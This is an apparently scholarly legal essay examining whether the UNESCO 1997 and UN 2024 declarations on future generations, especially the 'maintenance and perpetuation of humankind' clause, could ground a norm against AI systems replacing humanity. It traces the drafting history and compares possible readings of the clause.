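# The duty to perpetuate humankind in the UNESCO and UN declarations on future generations, and whether it forbids AI replacing humanity

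## Two declarations on future generations, and what AI replacing humanity would mean

Two international declarations deal entirely with what living people owe to people who do not exist yet. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted one in 1997. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, adopted the other in 2024. Neither mentions artificial intelligence by name, but both contain promises about the human future, so they are an obvious place to look for an international norm that forbids people to let AI systems replace humanity.

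### The texts of 1997 and 2024

The older text is UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (the 1997 Declaration). UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, proclaimed it in Paris on 12 November 1997, the last day of its 29th session. It has twelve preambular paragraphs and twelve articles, and fits on three printed pages. In the preamble, the delegates explained that they wrote it because they were convinced of a "moral obligation to formulate behavioural guidelines for the present generations". They also wrote that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened", without specifying by what.

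Most of the articles concern things that one generation passes on to the next in better or worse condition, such as ecosystems, the human genome, cultural heritage and peace. Article 3, the perpetuation clause, concerns humankind itself. In it the General Conference declared that people now living "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", that they should respect human dignity in doing so, and that nobody may undermine "the nature and form of human life". It is hard to tell at first sight how much the clause demands, because "perpetuation" is a strong word but people need only "strive" for it. Article 12 sets out how to put the declaration into practice, mostly through education and publicity. States, international organisations, individuals and public and private bodies should promote respect for the declaration's "ideals", and UNESCO should distribute the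 text as widely as possible.

The 2024 Declaration, in full the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), came out of the Summit of the Future, held in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. More than 130 heads of state and government attended, according to *Back to the Future?*, a commentary on the summit's results. The declaration is annex II of the 56-page resolution 79/1, *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September. It has a preamble, ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions, on subjects ranging from peace and gender equality to migration, declining birth rates and the return of cultural property to its country of origin.

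The leaders wanted governments to weigh the needs and interests of future people when making policy, with tools such as strategic foresight and impact assessments. In the preamble they defined future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", so children already born fall outside the term. The leaders also decided that the General Assembly would hold a high-level meeting to review how states have carried out the declaration. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, puts that meeting in 2028.

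Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, also calls the 2024 Declaration the first intergovernmental agreement in which states formally enshrined the interests of the unborn. That is true only if UNESCO's 1997 Declaration does not count. Governments adopted that text too, and its Article 1 already made present generations responsible for safeguarding the needs and interests of future ones. The 2024 Declaration cites the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development and later UN agreements on sustainable development, but not the UNESCO declaration.

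### Treaties, declarations and other instruments

Whether a text of this kind binds anyone depends in part on who adopted it and in what form.

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022 edition), UNESCO's founding treaty of 1945, gives it the task of contributing to peace and security by getting nations to collaborate in education, science and culture. Its General Conference meets in ordinary session every two years. Each member state has one vote, and a simple majority decides most matters. UN member states have the right to join UNESCO but don't have to, and UNESCO members may leave.

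The General Assembly is the UN's main forum for debate, where each of the 193 members has one vote. It approves the UN's budget and elects members of other UN organs, but on international issues it makes recommendations to states, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, and cannot legislate for them. Members adopt most of its resolutions without a vote, as they did the Pact for the Future, so the lack of a vote doesn't show that every government felt strongly about the contents.

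The clearest kind of binding text is the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, an instrument has to meet several conditions to be one:

- the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties;
- they must be states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties;
- international law must govern the agreement;
- the agreement must be in writing.

"Convention" is the usual title for a treaty open to many states, but the title normally has no legal effect of its own. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, typically by ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty's obligations.

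A UNESCO recommendation is weaker. The General Conference's *Rules of Procedure concerning recommendations to Member States and international conventions* define it as a text in which the Conference formulates principles and norms and invites member states to apply them at home, through legislation or other steps. Governments are free to decline, but UNESCO's Constitution requires each of them to submit the recommendation to its competent authorities within a year, and the rules require them to report on what they have done.

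The 1997 Declaration is not a recommendation in this sense. The Constitution provides for two kinds of proposal that the General Conference submits to member states, recommendations and conventions. The Conference made no provision for proposals to draft other kinds of normative instrument until a procedural resolution of 1978. The duties to submit and to report apply to recommendations and conventions, so a government that did nothing with the 1997 Declaration breached neither duty. The publisher's summary of *Standard-Setting in UNESCO*, a collection of the organisation's instruments, describes UNESCO's declarations as principles and norms "intended to inspire the action of Member States".

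Outside UNESCO, the word "declaration" has a broader meaning. According to the *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose it deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations and do not mean to bind themselves, as in the Rio Declaration. But the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China is a treaty. Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, which can be difficult to establish, according to the guide. Ordinarily, as the Department of Justice Canada defines the term, an international organ or conference approves the text, which may have political or moral force, and states neither sign nor ratify it. Both declarations on future generations came about this way.

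A General Assembly resolution is a formal decision of the Assembly on any subject, so the 2024 Declaration is both a declaration, by its title and content, and part of a resolution, by its form. The Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) describes the Assembly's decisions as "generally non-binding" but credits its resolutions with "important political and moral clout", because every UN member takes part. The description of the decisions as generally non-binding is standard, but the claim about clout may be slightly overstated, since the Campaign advocates for the UN.

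Lawyers use the term "soft law" for texts that states adopt as guidance or commitment without making them legally binding. The Asia Pacific Forum's *International Human Rights and the International Human Rights System*, a manual for state bodies that promote and protect human rights, contrasts soft law with the "hard law" of treaties and calls declarations "only persuasive". Soft law can still be worth having because states may later turn it into treaties, as the manual's example shows. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was only a statement of aspirations when the General Assembly adopted it in 1948. States then took almost two decades to turn its contents into treaties, finishing in 1966.

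Soft law can also become binding without a treaty, by becoming customary law. This is unwritten law that binds states because they generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. The International Law Commission, a UN body that works on codifying international law, set out the two elements it requires in conclusions that the General Assembly annexed to a resolution, *Identification of customary international law* (2019). The first is a general practice, meaning conduct that is widespread, representative and consistent among states. The second is *opinio juris*, meaning states' acceptance that the practice is a matter of legal right or obligation. Governments everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, for example, but this is not customary law because none of them believes that international law requires it. A resolution cannot create customary law by itself,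 though it may serve as evidence of it.

### What counts as AI replacement

AI replacement means an outcome that meets two conditions. First, AI systems take over the role people now have, which is roughly that of running economies and governments and deciding what happens next. Second, humans die out, or are left so few and so powerless that they no longer decide anything important about their own future.

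Most of the harm that AI could do falls short of replacing humanity. If somebody used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed ten million people, it would be among the worst crimes in history, but the survivors would still govern themselves and could change their laws in response. If the pathogen killed everyone, and the computers stopped a few weeks later when the power stations failed, AI would have contributed to human extinction, but nothing would have taken humanity's place. Whether anything takes humanity's place hardly matters for a duty to perpetuate humankind, since humankind ends either way, but it does matter to anyone who thinks a worthy successor could make up for the loss.

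Unemployment is also different from replacement. Machines might one day do all paid work, and people could then be comfortable or destitute. But they would not have been replaced as long as they raised children, chose their governments and could alter or switch off the machines. The line is not sharp, because the votes of a population that no longer produces or defends anything may carry less and less weight, and at some point unemployment would become replacement. The test is whether people still have a say, and wages are at best a rough sign of that.

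The definition includes a surviving remnant because extinction alone would be too narrow a test. If AI systems ran the planet and kept a few thousand people alive in a reserve, the human species would survive biologically, but it would be odd to deny that AI had replaced humanity. The definition does not specify how the replacement happens. It could result from an attack, a slow drift that nobody planned, or a deliberate choice by people who favour AI successors and would not regard the result as a loss.

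The question is topical because people who work on AI now say humans could go extinct within their own lifetimes. In September 2026, a safety researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Other researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, though Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* adds that many mainstream researchers and industry leaders put the odds lower.

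These figures are personal judgements rather than measurements. They also concern the death of all humans, which is only one form that replacement could take. The legal question does not depend on them, because states outlaw many things they consider unlikely, and a norm against replacement could make sense at odds far below 10%.

### What a legal norm against replacement would need

International law forbids AI from replacing humanity only if four conditions all hold.

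1. There must be words that cover the case. Some provision has to reach AI replacement, in its plain meaning or on a reasonable interpretation. A treaty on clean rivers may bind every state on Earth and still be of no use here.
2. The norm must bind someone. "Present generations" cannot sign a treaty or appear before a court, so the duty has to fall on identifiable states, and perhaps through them on the companies that build AI.
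3. The duty must survive there being no beneficiaries. Usually a person who breaks a duty wrongs somebody. If humanity comes to an end, the future generations in whose name the declarations speak never come to exist, and it is unclear whom their absence would wrong. Either the duty is owed to someone else, such as people alive today, or it has to be a duty that is owed to no one in particular.
4. The norm must have legal force, which means that it has to rest on a treaty, on customary law or on some other recognised source of law.

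The links do not all have to come from the same document. A lawyer might take the wording from the 1997 Declaration and the legal force from a human rights treaty that states have already ratified, but would then have to show that the treaty's own terms cover the end of humankind. If the wording of a text does not cover AI replacement, the text contains no norm against it. If only legal force is missing, a moral or political norm remains, which governments can invoke against each other in negotiations but no court can enforce.

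## How the UNESCO text was drafted, 1994 to 1997

The perpetuation clause began as a right in 1994, when a group of experts wrote that the people of future generations are entitled to humanity's continued existence. Over the next three years, UNESCO turned this entitlement into something that present generations should strive for. When a treaty's wording is unclear, lawyers look at its drafting history to find out what the negotiators meant, and they can do the same with a declaration. For this clause, the relevant questions are what the drafters feared and which stronger promises they considered and gave up.

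### Cousteau's petition and the La Laguna meeting

In 1975 the French oceanographer and film-maker Jacques Cousteau published an article in English, "A Bill of Rights for Future Generations". It ended with a draft declaration that three American academics had written on his initiative, according to Mac Farlane (1998), in *Los derechos humanos de las generaciones futuras*. Mac Farlane, a Chilean legal adviser, calls Cousteau the first to use "future generations" to mean people not yet living, and not just people's own children. This gives him slightly too much credit, since UNESCO's World Heritage Convention of 1972 already obliged states to pass on their heritage to future generations, though it didn't explain the term.

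Cousteau offered the draft to the UN Secretary-General, hoping that the General Assembly would adopt it. It never did, and the text became a five-article petition. Mac Farlane reports more than four million signatures. The Cousteau Society, which Cousteau founded, now gives nine million and dates the campaign to the early 1990s, so the two figures probably come from different stages of the campaign. The petition's first article gives future generations a right to "an uncontaminated and undamaged Earth". Cousteau was thinking mainly of pollution. In a companion text, the "Decalogue of the Sea", he warned about tanker accidents, pesticides in the tissue of Arctic seals, and coal burning that might one day flood the streets of Washington with 30 to 45 metres of water.

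UNESCO became a partner in the campaign in 1993. That November its Director-General, Federico Mayor, began organising a meeting of experts on the rights of future generations. The University of La Laguna in Tenerife hosted it on 25 and 26 February 1994. About thirty jurists, doctors, scientists and politicians from some twenty countries attended, including Cousteau and Mayor. They adopted by consensus a "Universal Declaration of the Human Rights of Future Generations", usually known as the La Laguna Declaration.

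Two other texts have also been called the La Laguna Declaration, so it is easy to look up the wrong one. The United Nations' *La Laguna Declaration* (1993) came out of a colloquium on reforming human rights institutions, held at the same university in November 1992. Ibrahim, in *Responsibilities of the Present Generation in Ensuring Peace and Security*, uses the name for UNESCO's 1997 declaration, although he took part in the 1994 meeting.

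The experts of 1994 wrote fourteen articles. The first repeats Cousteau's first article almost word for word and adds a right to a clean sky. Mac Farlane sorts the others into rights that were more or less new, such as the right to know one's origins, and existing rights whose violation could seriously harm later generations. Article 5 forbids holding future people individually responsible for past crimes by their relatives or nation, unless they profit from those crimes. Article 6 protects their property against laws that would unfairly make them pay for the needs of the moment.

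The experts were just as ambitious about enforcement. In Article 13 they gave future people an inalienable right, valid against "every source of power", to exercise all the human rights that the international community guarantees. In Article 14 they called on states to pass laws and cooperate internationally to protect these rights.

Mac Farlane cites the jurist Karel Vasak, who claimed that the text immediately acquired a "singular legal force". This claim is hard to defend because the experts did not act for any government, and Saruwatari Zavala, in *Origen del concepto de generaciones futuras en el derecho internacional*, points out that only governmental or intergovernmental bodies can adopt a normative instrument. She sees the meeting's main contribution as the process it started at UNESCO.

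### The Executive Board's doubts about rights

Mayor took the La Laguna Declaration to UNESCO's Executive Board, the smaller body of member states that supervises the organisation's work between General Conferences. UNESCO filed it as 145 EX/41, which means document 41 of the Board's 145th session. The Board's members liked the idea and encouraged Mayor to show the text to the UN Secretary-General and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. But they also raised questions about what kind of rights these were:

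- Are the rights of future generations legal or moral?
- Are they human rights, or rights under international law in some looser sense?
- Do they belong to individuals or to a collective?

These questions mattered because a legal right normally comes with some way of claiming it, and an individual right needs an individual to hold it, but future individuals do not exist yet. The last question is especially important for a right to the perpetuation of humanity, since it is difficult to see how that right could belong to one future person rather than to humanity as a whole. The members' doubts were enough for UNESCO to choose responsibilities over rights.

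Mayor's staff then consulted experts around the world, some of whom suggested that the General Conference adopt a declaration to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the UN and UNESCO in 1995. The staff prepared a new draft and examined whether the law could protect people who had not yet been born. At this point the Uruguayan jurist Héctor Gros Espiell gave Mayor his own text, "Future Generations and Human Rights". Saruwatari Zavala describes it as an alternative approach, concerned with the responsibilities of present generations.

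The Board received both approaches at its 147th session, in document 147 EX/16. Annex I was a preliminary "Declaration on the Rights of Future Generations", and annex II was a preliminary declaration on future generations and human rights. Annex II has nearly the same title as Gros Espiell's text, so it was presumably that text or closely based on it.

The Board did not favour the first annex and concluded that the instrument should centre on the responsibilities and obligations of people now living. Some members asked UNESCO to replace "rights of future generations" with "interests and needs of future generations", because other international instruments already used the language of interests and benefits. Another suggestion was to make the text a declaration with moral and ethical force rather than a binding instrument.

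These reasons are rather weak. Earlier texts refer to interests, which is a reason to keep the same term, but it does not show that future people have no rights. Saruwatari Zavala relies on UNESCO documents from 1995 and 1997 that describe the debate in retrospect, and she does not name the members who spoke. It is therefore unclear whether they had philosophical objections or simply did not want to create claims against their own governments, since either motive would have led them to the same wording.

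A declaration could also appeal to people who wanted more than moral force. Gros Espiell then chaired the legal commission of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which was drafting a separate declaration on the human genome. He recommended starting with a declaration for that project, too. Gros Espiell (1996) explained in *El proyecto de Declaración Universal sobre el Genoma Humano* that a convention usually needs 10 to 15 years to enter into force, whereas states can apply a declaration from the day they adopt it. He expected a convention to come later, as had happened with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but thought a declaration could have legal effects in the meantime if states accepted and applied it.

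Gros Espiell was writing about the genome, so we can't attribute this plan to the Board members who discussed future generations. But some of them chose a declaration for its moral force, and he regarded that form as a first step towards binding law.

### From the draft of 1995 to adoption

Mayor had the text rewritten around responsibilities and submitted this preliminary draft to the General Conference of 1995 as document 28 C/INF.20, dated 4 November. The Conference received it for information only, so the anniversary passed without a declaration. UNESCO's approved programme for 1996 and 1997 provided only for an international consultation to examine whether such a text was possible. The Board asked for one addition, on the equity and solidarity that present generations owe to the least protected groups among them. In the final preamble, this became a reference to "intra-generational solidarity".

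UNESCO and a criminological research centre from Messina next convened high-level experts in Taormina, Sicily, on 19 and 20 June 1996. The experts closely reviewed the 1995 draft and produced a new one, "The Protection of Future Generations", with a preamble and thirteen articles. Article 1 concerned future generations' freedom of choice. The experts at La Laguna had already included freedom to choose an economic, social and political system, but the 1995 draft lacked it, so the Taormina experts were restoring an earlier idea. Saruwatari Zavala, however, calls it a novel prerogative for people who do not exist. Freedom of choice is Article 2 in the final text.

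In Article 13, they also provided for a body to make the application of the declaration more effective. Governments objected to this body almost immediately. None of the earlier versions that Saruwatari Zavala describes had included one.

On 16 January 1997 Mayor sent the Taormina draft to member states in a circular letter. By 4 April he had replies from fifteen: Bulgaria, China, Cuba, Finland, Greece, Honduras, Iceland, Jordan, Nepal, the Philippines, Poland, Russia, Slovakia, Uruguay and Zambia. All fifteen agreed that UNESCO should adopt the instrument. This shows only limited support, because they made up less than a tenth of the membership and a government with no interest in the subject could ignore the letter. France, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan had not replied by then.

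The replies contained two reservations, one about the term "future generations" in Article 1 and the other about the proposed implementation body. They also contained two proposals for new articles, one on a fundamental right of future generations to education and one on the availability of information technology. Saruwatari Zavala does not record which states made them.

The declaration that the General Conference adopted in November 1997 no longer provided for an implementation body, only the softer measures of Article 12. Article 10 included education, but as an instrument for peace and development rather than as a right, and no article covered information technology. The title had also changed, from the protection of future generations back to the responsibilities of present ones.

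The Cousteau Society describes the UNESCO text as Cousteau's, reworked by international jurists. That is a fair account of its origins, but the petition had asked for a right and UNESCO did not grant one. The Society evidently considered the matter unresolved, because in October 2001 Cousteau's widow, Francine, took the petition to Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General.

### How the clause on the human species changed

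The experts at La Laguna covered the survival of humanity in Article 3 of their text, under the heading of a right to life and to the preservation of the human species. UNESCO kept the subject and the article number. In the comparison below, the La Laguna wording is translated from the Spanish.

| | La Laguna, Article 3 (1994), printed by Mac Farlane | Final text, Article 3 (1997), UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
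| Who appears in the clause | People of future generations, as holders of a right | Present generations, who "should strive" |
| What they are to have or ensure | Life, and "the maintenance and perpetuation of Humanity" in the diverse expressions of its identity | "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for human dignity |
| General prohibition | Nobody may harm "the human form of life" in any way | Nobody may undermine "the nature and form of human life" in any way |
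| Acts named as examples | Acts that irreversibly and definitively compromise the preservation of the human species, or its genome and genetic heritage; acts that tend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | None |

Saruwatari Zavala does not quote the clause from the 1995 and 1996 drafts, so the date of each change is uncertain. The change from a right to a responsibility was very likely made in 1995, since the Board had just asked for it. The central phrase stayed in through every round of drafting, and the official Spanish version, UNESCO's *Declaración sobre las Responsabilidades de las Generaciones Actuales* (1997), uses the same two nouns as the La Laguna text, *mantenimiento* and *perpetuación*.

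In the rest of the clause, the drafters weakened the positive half by replacing a right to humanity's continued existence with a much weaker call for an effort to ensure it. They kept the prohibition strict and extended it from the "form" of human life to its "nature and form". But they removed the examples, including a ban on acts that irreversibly compromise the preservation of the species, which most directly stated what a norm against human extinction would need.

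Part of that ban reappears in Article 6 of the final text, on the human genome and biodiversity, which states that scientific and technological progress should not "impair or compromise the preservation of the human and other species". This is broader than the La Laguna wording because it covers other species and does not require the damage to be irreversible, but it applies only to science and technology and not, for example, to a war fought with existing weapons. "Should not" also replaced an outright prohibition. In Saruwatari Zavala's view, the protection of the genome became less precise too, since the experts of 1994 had clearly forbidden irreversible changes to it. The clause no longer mentions the destruction of national, ethnic, racial or religious groups, a reference that echoed the Genocide Convention of 1948.

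The preamble changed in a similar way. At La Laguna the experts had recognised humanity's right to its own perpetuation and blamed the activities of preceding generations for threatening it. In 1997 the delegates removed both the right and the blame, and wrote only that humankind's existence was under threat.

### The dangers that the drafters discussed

The La Laguna text devotes more space to environmental damage than to any other danger. It criticizes rich countries for squandering non-renewable resources, and Article 9 asks states, individuals and companies not to worsen the climate or reduce biodiversity. These concerns came directly from Cousteau's campaign and reappear in Articles 4 and 5 of the final declaration.

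In Article 11 of their draft, the experts demanded protection from the scourge of war and from the lasting effects of past conflicts, "especially" the use of prohibited weapons and weapons of mass destruction. This description covers nuclear weapons, although the article does not name them. In 1995 Cousteau resigned as president of a French government council on the rights of future generations in protest against France's nuclear tests in the Pacific. The final text no longer mentions mass destruction, and its Article 9 refers more vaguely to the use of weapons "contrary to humanitarian principles".

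The third danger was genetics. Neither version of Article 3 mentions cloning, but UNESCO dealt with it in the parallel declaration on the human genome, which the General Conference adopted on 11 November 1997, one day before the declaration on future generations. There UNESCO treated reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity and warned that germ-line interventions, meaning changes that people pass on to their descendants, could be too. Gros Espiell worked on both declarations, and they share some vocabulary. In 1993 the chair of the bioethics committee, Noëlle Lenoir, had already listed safeguarding the human species among the principles for a genome text. The words "nature and form of human life" were therefore probably aimed mainly at genetic engineering.

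Saruwatari Zavala mentions computing once in her account, in connection with a proposed article on the availability of information technology. Its proposer regarded computers as something future people should have, not as a danger to them. Intelligent machines appear in neither her account nor the La Laguna text. She condenses years of meetings into a few pages, so the Board's minutes may contain a passing remark, but a serious discussion of machines as a threat to humanity would probably have left some trace in the drafts.

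The declaration may still apply to machines, although it does not mention them, because the drafters did not limit themselves to the technologies they knew. At La Laguna they asked for constant watchfulness over scientific and technical progress "in all domains", so that it would not harm life on Earth or the well-being of future generations. UNESCO kept a shorter version in Article 4, under which present generations should ensure that progress "in all fields" does not harm life on Earth. Gros Espiell similarly wanted the genome declaration to be general and flexible, because its drafters could not foresee everything science would go on to produce.

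## What "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" requires

Article 3 of UNESCO's 1997 Declaration says that people now living "should strive" to keep humankind in existence while respecting human dignity. Its second sentence, which begins with "Consequently", forbids people to undermine the nature and form of human life "in any way whatsoever". The article can be read as requiring little more than not starting a nuclear war, or as requiring people to have children and not alter their genes.

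### How lawyers would interpret the article

Lawyers interpret treaties using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes the preamble and the other articles. They may then consult the drafting record, either to confirm that meaning or to settle it if the wording is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. If a treaty has several equally official language versions, they presume that all of them mean the same thing and look for the meaning that best reconciles any differences.

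These rules apply to the 1997 Declaration only by analogy, since it is not a treaty. The analogy is reasonable because any official text raises the same questions about wording and purpose. But treaty negotiators have good reason to argue over a single verb, since another government may one day hold them to their exact words, and UNESCO's delegates had much less reason to. Small differences in wording are therefore weaker evidence of what the delegates intended than they would be in a treaty, and the Declaration's general purpose should count for more.

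UNESCO published the declaration in six languages, and no article states which version prevails. The English, French and Spanish versions differ in several places, some of which matter for Article 3.

### The duty to strive

"Should strive" is one of the weaker expressions in the declaration, because people can strive for something without achieving it. Under Article 5(2), by contrast, present generations "should ensure" that future ones are not exposed to pollution which may endanger "their health or their existence itself". Taken literally, the declaration gives people a stricter duty not to poison their descendants than to keep humankind in existence.

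That would be a strange ranking. The weak verb more likely reflects a practical limit than doubt about whether survival matters. A generation can control its own pollution, but it can't guarantee that humankind will survive, since a large enough asteroid could cause extinction whatever anyone did.

The French version, UNESCO's *Déclaration sur les responsabilités des générations présentes envers les générations futures* (1997), matches the English here, with *devraient s'efforcer*. The Spanish version uses the stronger verb *deben*, "must", but it uses *deben* or a similar verb almost everywhere the English has "should", including in the articles on pollution and discrimination. The stronger verb was evidently the translator's habit, not evidence that anybody meant Article 3 to be especially strict.

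A duty to make an effort is still a duty, and one can judge compliance by what people do before the outcome is known. A government that ignored a serious threat to humankind that it knew about would not be striving, even if humankind happened to survive. If it took every reasonable measure and failed, it would have complied.

"Maintenance" and "perpetuation" may be near-synonyms, which legal texts often pair. If they differ, maintenance means keeping something in good order and perpetuation means making it last. The French version gives this reading some support. It uses *maintien* in Article 3 and again in Article 5(3), which concerns the natural resources necessary for the *maintien* of human life, where the English has "sustaining". Maintaining humankind would then include keeping people alive and provided for. The distinction would matter if humanity shrank from eight billion people to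 a few thousand who went on having children. Humankind would continue, but it would be hard to argue that it had been maintained.

Together, the preamble and Article 4 suggest that each generation has to hand humankind on to the next, which then owes the same duty. In the preamble, the delegates called for solidarity between generations "for the perpetuation of humankind". "Perpetuation" sounds like a demand for eternity, which no generation could meet, but the French text has *continuité*, which suggests something more modest. In Article 4, the delegates described each generation as inheriting the Earth temporarily.

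The article uses both a collective term, "humankind", and an individual one, "the human person". People should try to preserve humankind, but only by means that respect the dignity of each person. This limit is clearer in the French text, because *dans le respect de la dignité* has no equivalent of the "due" in "due respect". An English-speaking government might take "due" to mean that it can weigh dignity against survival and decide that survival is more important.

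Humankind may also be more than a species. In all three languages, the delegates referred to the human species in Article 6 but to humankind, *humanité* or *humanidad* in Article 3, and when a term changes within a document, the meaning often changes too. The *Déclaration universelle des droits de l'humanité* (2025), which played no part in UNESCO's drafting, suggests what the wider term might cover. It defines humanity to include all human individuals and organisations in past, present and future generations, and bases humanity's continuity on the link between these generations. Under a definition like this, keeping some *Homo sapiens* alive in a reserve would not be enough to perpetuate humankind.

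The difference in terms is only weak evidence, though. The La Laguna experts put a right to the perpetuation of "Humanity" under a heading about preserving "the human species", so they treated the terms as more or less interchangeable. Article 2 is a better argument against the reserve, because under it people should make every effort to ensure that future generations have full freedom of choice over their political, economic and social systems, and the inhabitants of a reserve would have none.

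### The prohibition and the word "Consequently"

In the second sentence, the delegates replaced "should" with "must not". The articles of the English version use "must" only here and in Article 6, under which the human genome "must be protected". Both passages concern human biology, which fits the evidence that the drafters were worried about genetic engineering. The word "must" shows where the delegates were least willing to allow exceptions, but it does not make the sentence legally binding in a declaration that is otherwise non-binding.

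"Consequently" seems odd at first, because a strict prohibition doesn't normally follow from a duty to try. The word comes from the La Laguna text, whose article on the human species began with a right to life and to the perpetuation of humanity. The experts attached the prohibition to this right with *por consiguiente*, "consequently". That inference was sound, because a right implies that others must not violate it. UNESCO then changed the right into a duty to strive but kept "consequently".

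The inference still works in the final text, but differently. A doctor should strive to keep her patients alive. She cannot fully control whether she succeeds, but she can refrain from poisoning them, and her duty implies that she must. Similarly, a generation that should try to perpetuate humankind must at least not undermine it.

The basis for the prohibition is less clear. "Consequently" could refer to the whole first sentence or only to the words just before it, on dignity. If the prohibition depends on dignity alone, it is mostly about individuals, and a typical violation would be a degrading experiment on an embryo or a patient. If it depends on perpetuation, it is about threats to humankind as a whole. The La Laguna version supports the link with perpetuation, since the experts did not mention dignity in that article. The most natural reading of the final text is that the prohibition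 depends on both.

If the reasons for the prohibition are perpetuation and dignity, it doesn't cover a change to human life that threatens neither. The phrase "in any way whatsoever" is consistent with this limit, because it refers to the means by which people might undermine human life, such as a virus, a law or surgery, and doesn't extend the prohibition to changes that don't undermine it.

The terms differ slightly between the languages. The French *atteinte* covers any infringement, deliberate or not, while the Spanish *atentar contra* usually describes a deliberate attack. The English "undermine" lies between the two and fits slow erosion particularly well. All three terms imply damage rather than mere change, but they do not settle whether unintended harm counts. A lawyer who wanted to apply the prohibition to a gradual drift towards AI control would do better with the English or French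 version than with the Spanish.

"Nature and form of human life" is the vaguest phrase in the article. The experts of 1994 wrote of "the human form of life", and their preamble referred to the existence of a single human form of life. They were presumably thinking of humanity as one form that life takes, which extinction would destroy. UNESCO's wording concerns the characteristics of human life. It would be a weak argument that killing everyone leaves those characteristics unaltered up to the end, because a person who burns a painting has surely damaged its form. A rule that forbade people to redesign humans but allowed them to exterminate humans would also make no sense in a clause about perpetuation.

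The word "nature" need not refer only to genes, either. Mac Farlane, when discussing who holds the La Laguna rights, describes human nature as common to all members of the species and as the raw material of personhood. If UNESCO's delegates meant something like this, the prohibition would cover more than DNA, but it would be much harder to say what violates it.

Saruwatari Zavala comments briefly on Article 3 in a passage about the health of the species. She takes it to forbid everything that irreversibly compromises the perpetuation of the human species, or the nature or form of human life, such as genetic manipulation that attacks or destroys an ethnic or racial group. This fairly describes the La Laguna text, which she cites at the same point, but the final Article 3 mentions neither irreversibility nor ethnic groups. She cites UNESCO's 2005 bioethics declaration for the genetic example,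 but the relevant article, as she reproduces it, only calls for due regard to the effects of the life sciences on future generations. More usefully, she lists the perpetuation of the species separately from the nature and form of human life, and so does not treat Article 3 as being only about genetics.

### Four readings of the clause

Article 3 as a whole allows at least four readings:

- **Non-destruction:** people must not wipe humankind out.
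- **Births:** people must keep humankind going, which includes having enough children.
- **Form:** people must preserve humans as a biological kind.
- **Conditions:** people must preserve the conditions in which humankind can continue, and later generations can do the rest.

They agree about a war that kills everybody, but not about less violent cases.

| Reading | A war kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children | Parents alter genes that their children pass on | People use up what later generations need to survive |
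|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-destruction | Breach | No breach | No breach | Breach only if humankind dies out |
| Births | Breach | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Form | Breach | Unclear | Breach | No breach in itself |
| Conditions | Breach | No breach | Usually no breach | Breach |

The non-destruction reading fits the preamble well. The delegates recorded there that the very existence of humankind was under threat, and the minimum response to such a threat is not to carry it out. The reading also fits Article 6, under which scientific and technological progress should not impair or compromise the preservation of the human species. But it makes the first sentence of Article 3 too weak, because someone who only refrains from killing is not striving to ensure anything. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, and governments could deflect it but chose to save the money.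 They would clearly not have tried to perpetuate humankind, even though they had not destroyed it themselves.

The births reading rests on the word "perpetuation", since a species that stops reproducing dies out. Almost nothing else in the declaration supports it. The declaration does not mention births, families or population size in any of its twelve articles, although it covers pollution, education and cultural heritage in some detail. Article 6 refers to "the human and other species" together, and people normally preserve other species by leaving them alone and protecting their habitat. Conservationists do breed some endangered animals in captivity, so the phrase does not rule out a duty to ensure births, but it hardly suggests one.

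If Article 3 required only the preservation of people's biological form, it would largely repeat Article 6, which already protects the human genome. That objection is not decisive, because the declaration repeats itself elsewhere. The bigger problem is that this requirement could be met while preserving very few people, or while keeping them in conditions that contradict Article 2. The form reading is plausible only for the prohibition in Article 3's second sentence.

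The conditions reading has the most support in the surrounding articles. Under Article 5, present generations should preserve living conditions and the natural resources needed to sustain human life and its development. They should also consider how major projects might affect future generations before carrying them out, and the delegates did not limit this to dams and power stations. Article 2 adds a political condition, freedom of choice. The common idea is that people now living should leave their successors able to live and to decide for themselves. Article 5 mainly concerns the environment, but humankind could die out on a clean planet with plenty of resources. Article 3 therefore adds to the other articles by covering dangers that have little to do with ecology, such as an engineered pathogen.

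Article 4 is of limited help here. Its first sentence makes present generations responsible for bequeathing an Earth that human activity will not one day irreversibly damage. An Earth without people might be ecologically healthy, so their disappearance need not count as damage in this sense, although a bequest presupposes someone to receive it. The article later says that each generation "should take care" that technological progress does not harm "life on Earth", which is more useful because that life includes humans. The French version is firmer, using *veillera* ("will see to it") where the English has "should take care".

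Saruwatari Zavala argues that progress itself does not affect the human species and that only its application does, with nuclear energy as her main example. The distinction makes sense for physics, since the equations were harmless until somebody built a reactor or a bomb. It works less well for technologies that could escape control in the laboratory, before anyone has decided to apply them. Articles 4 and 6 cover progress in general, so people can invoke them before a technology is applied.

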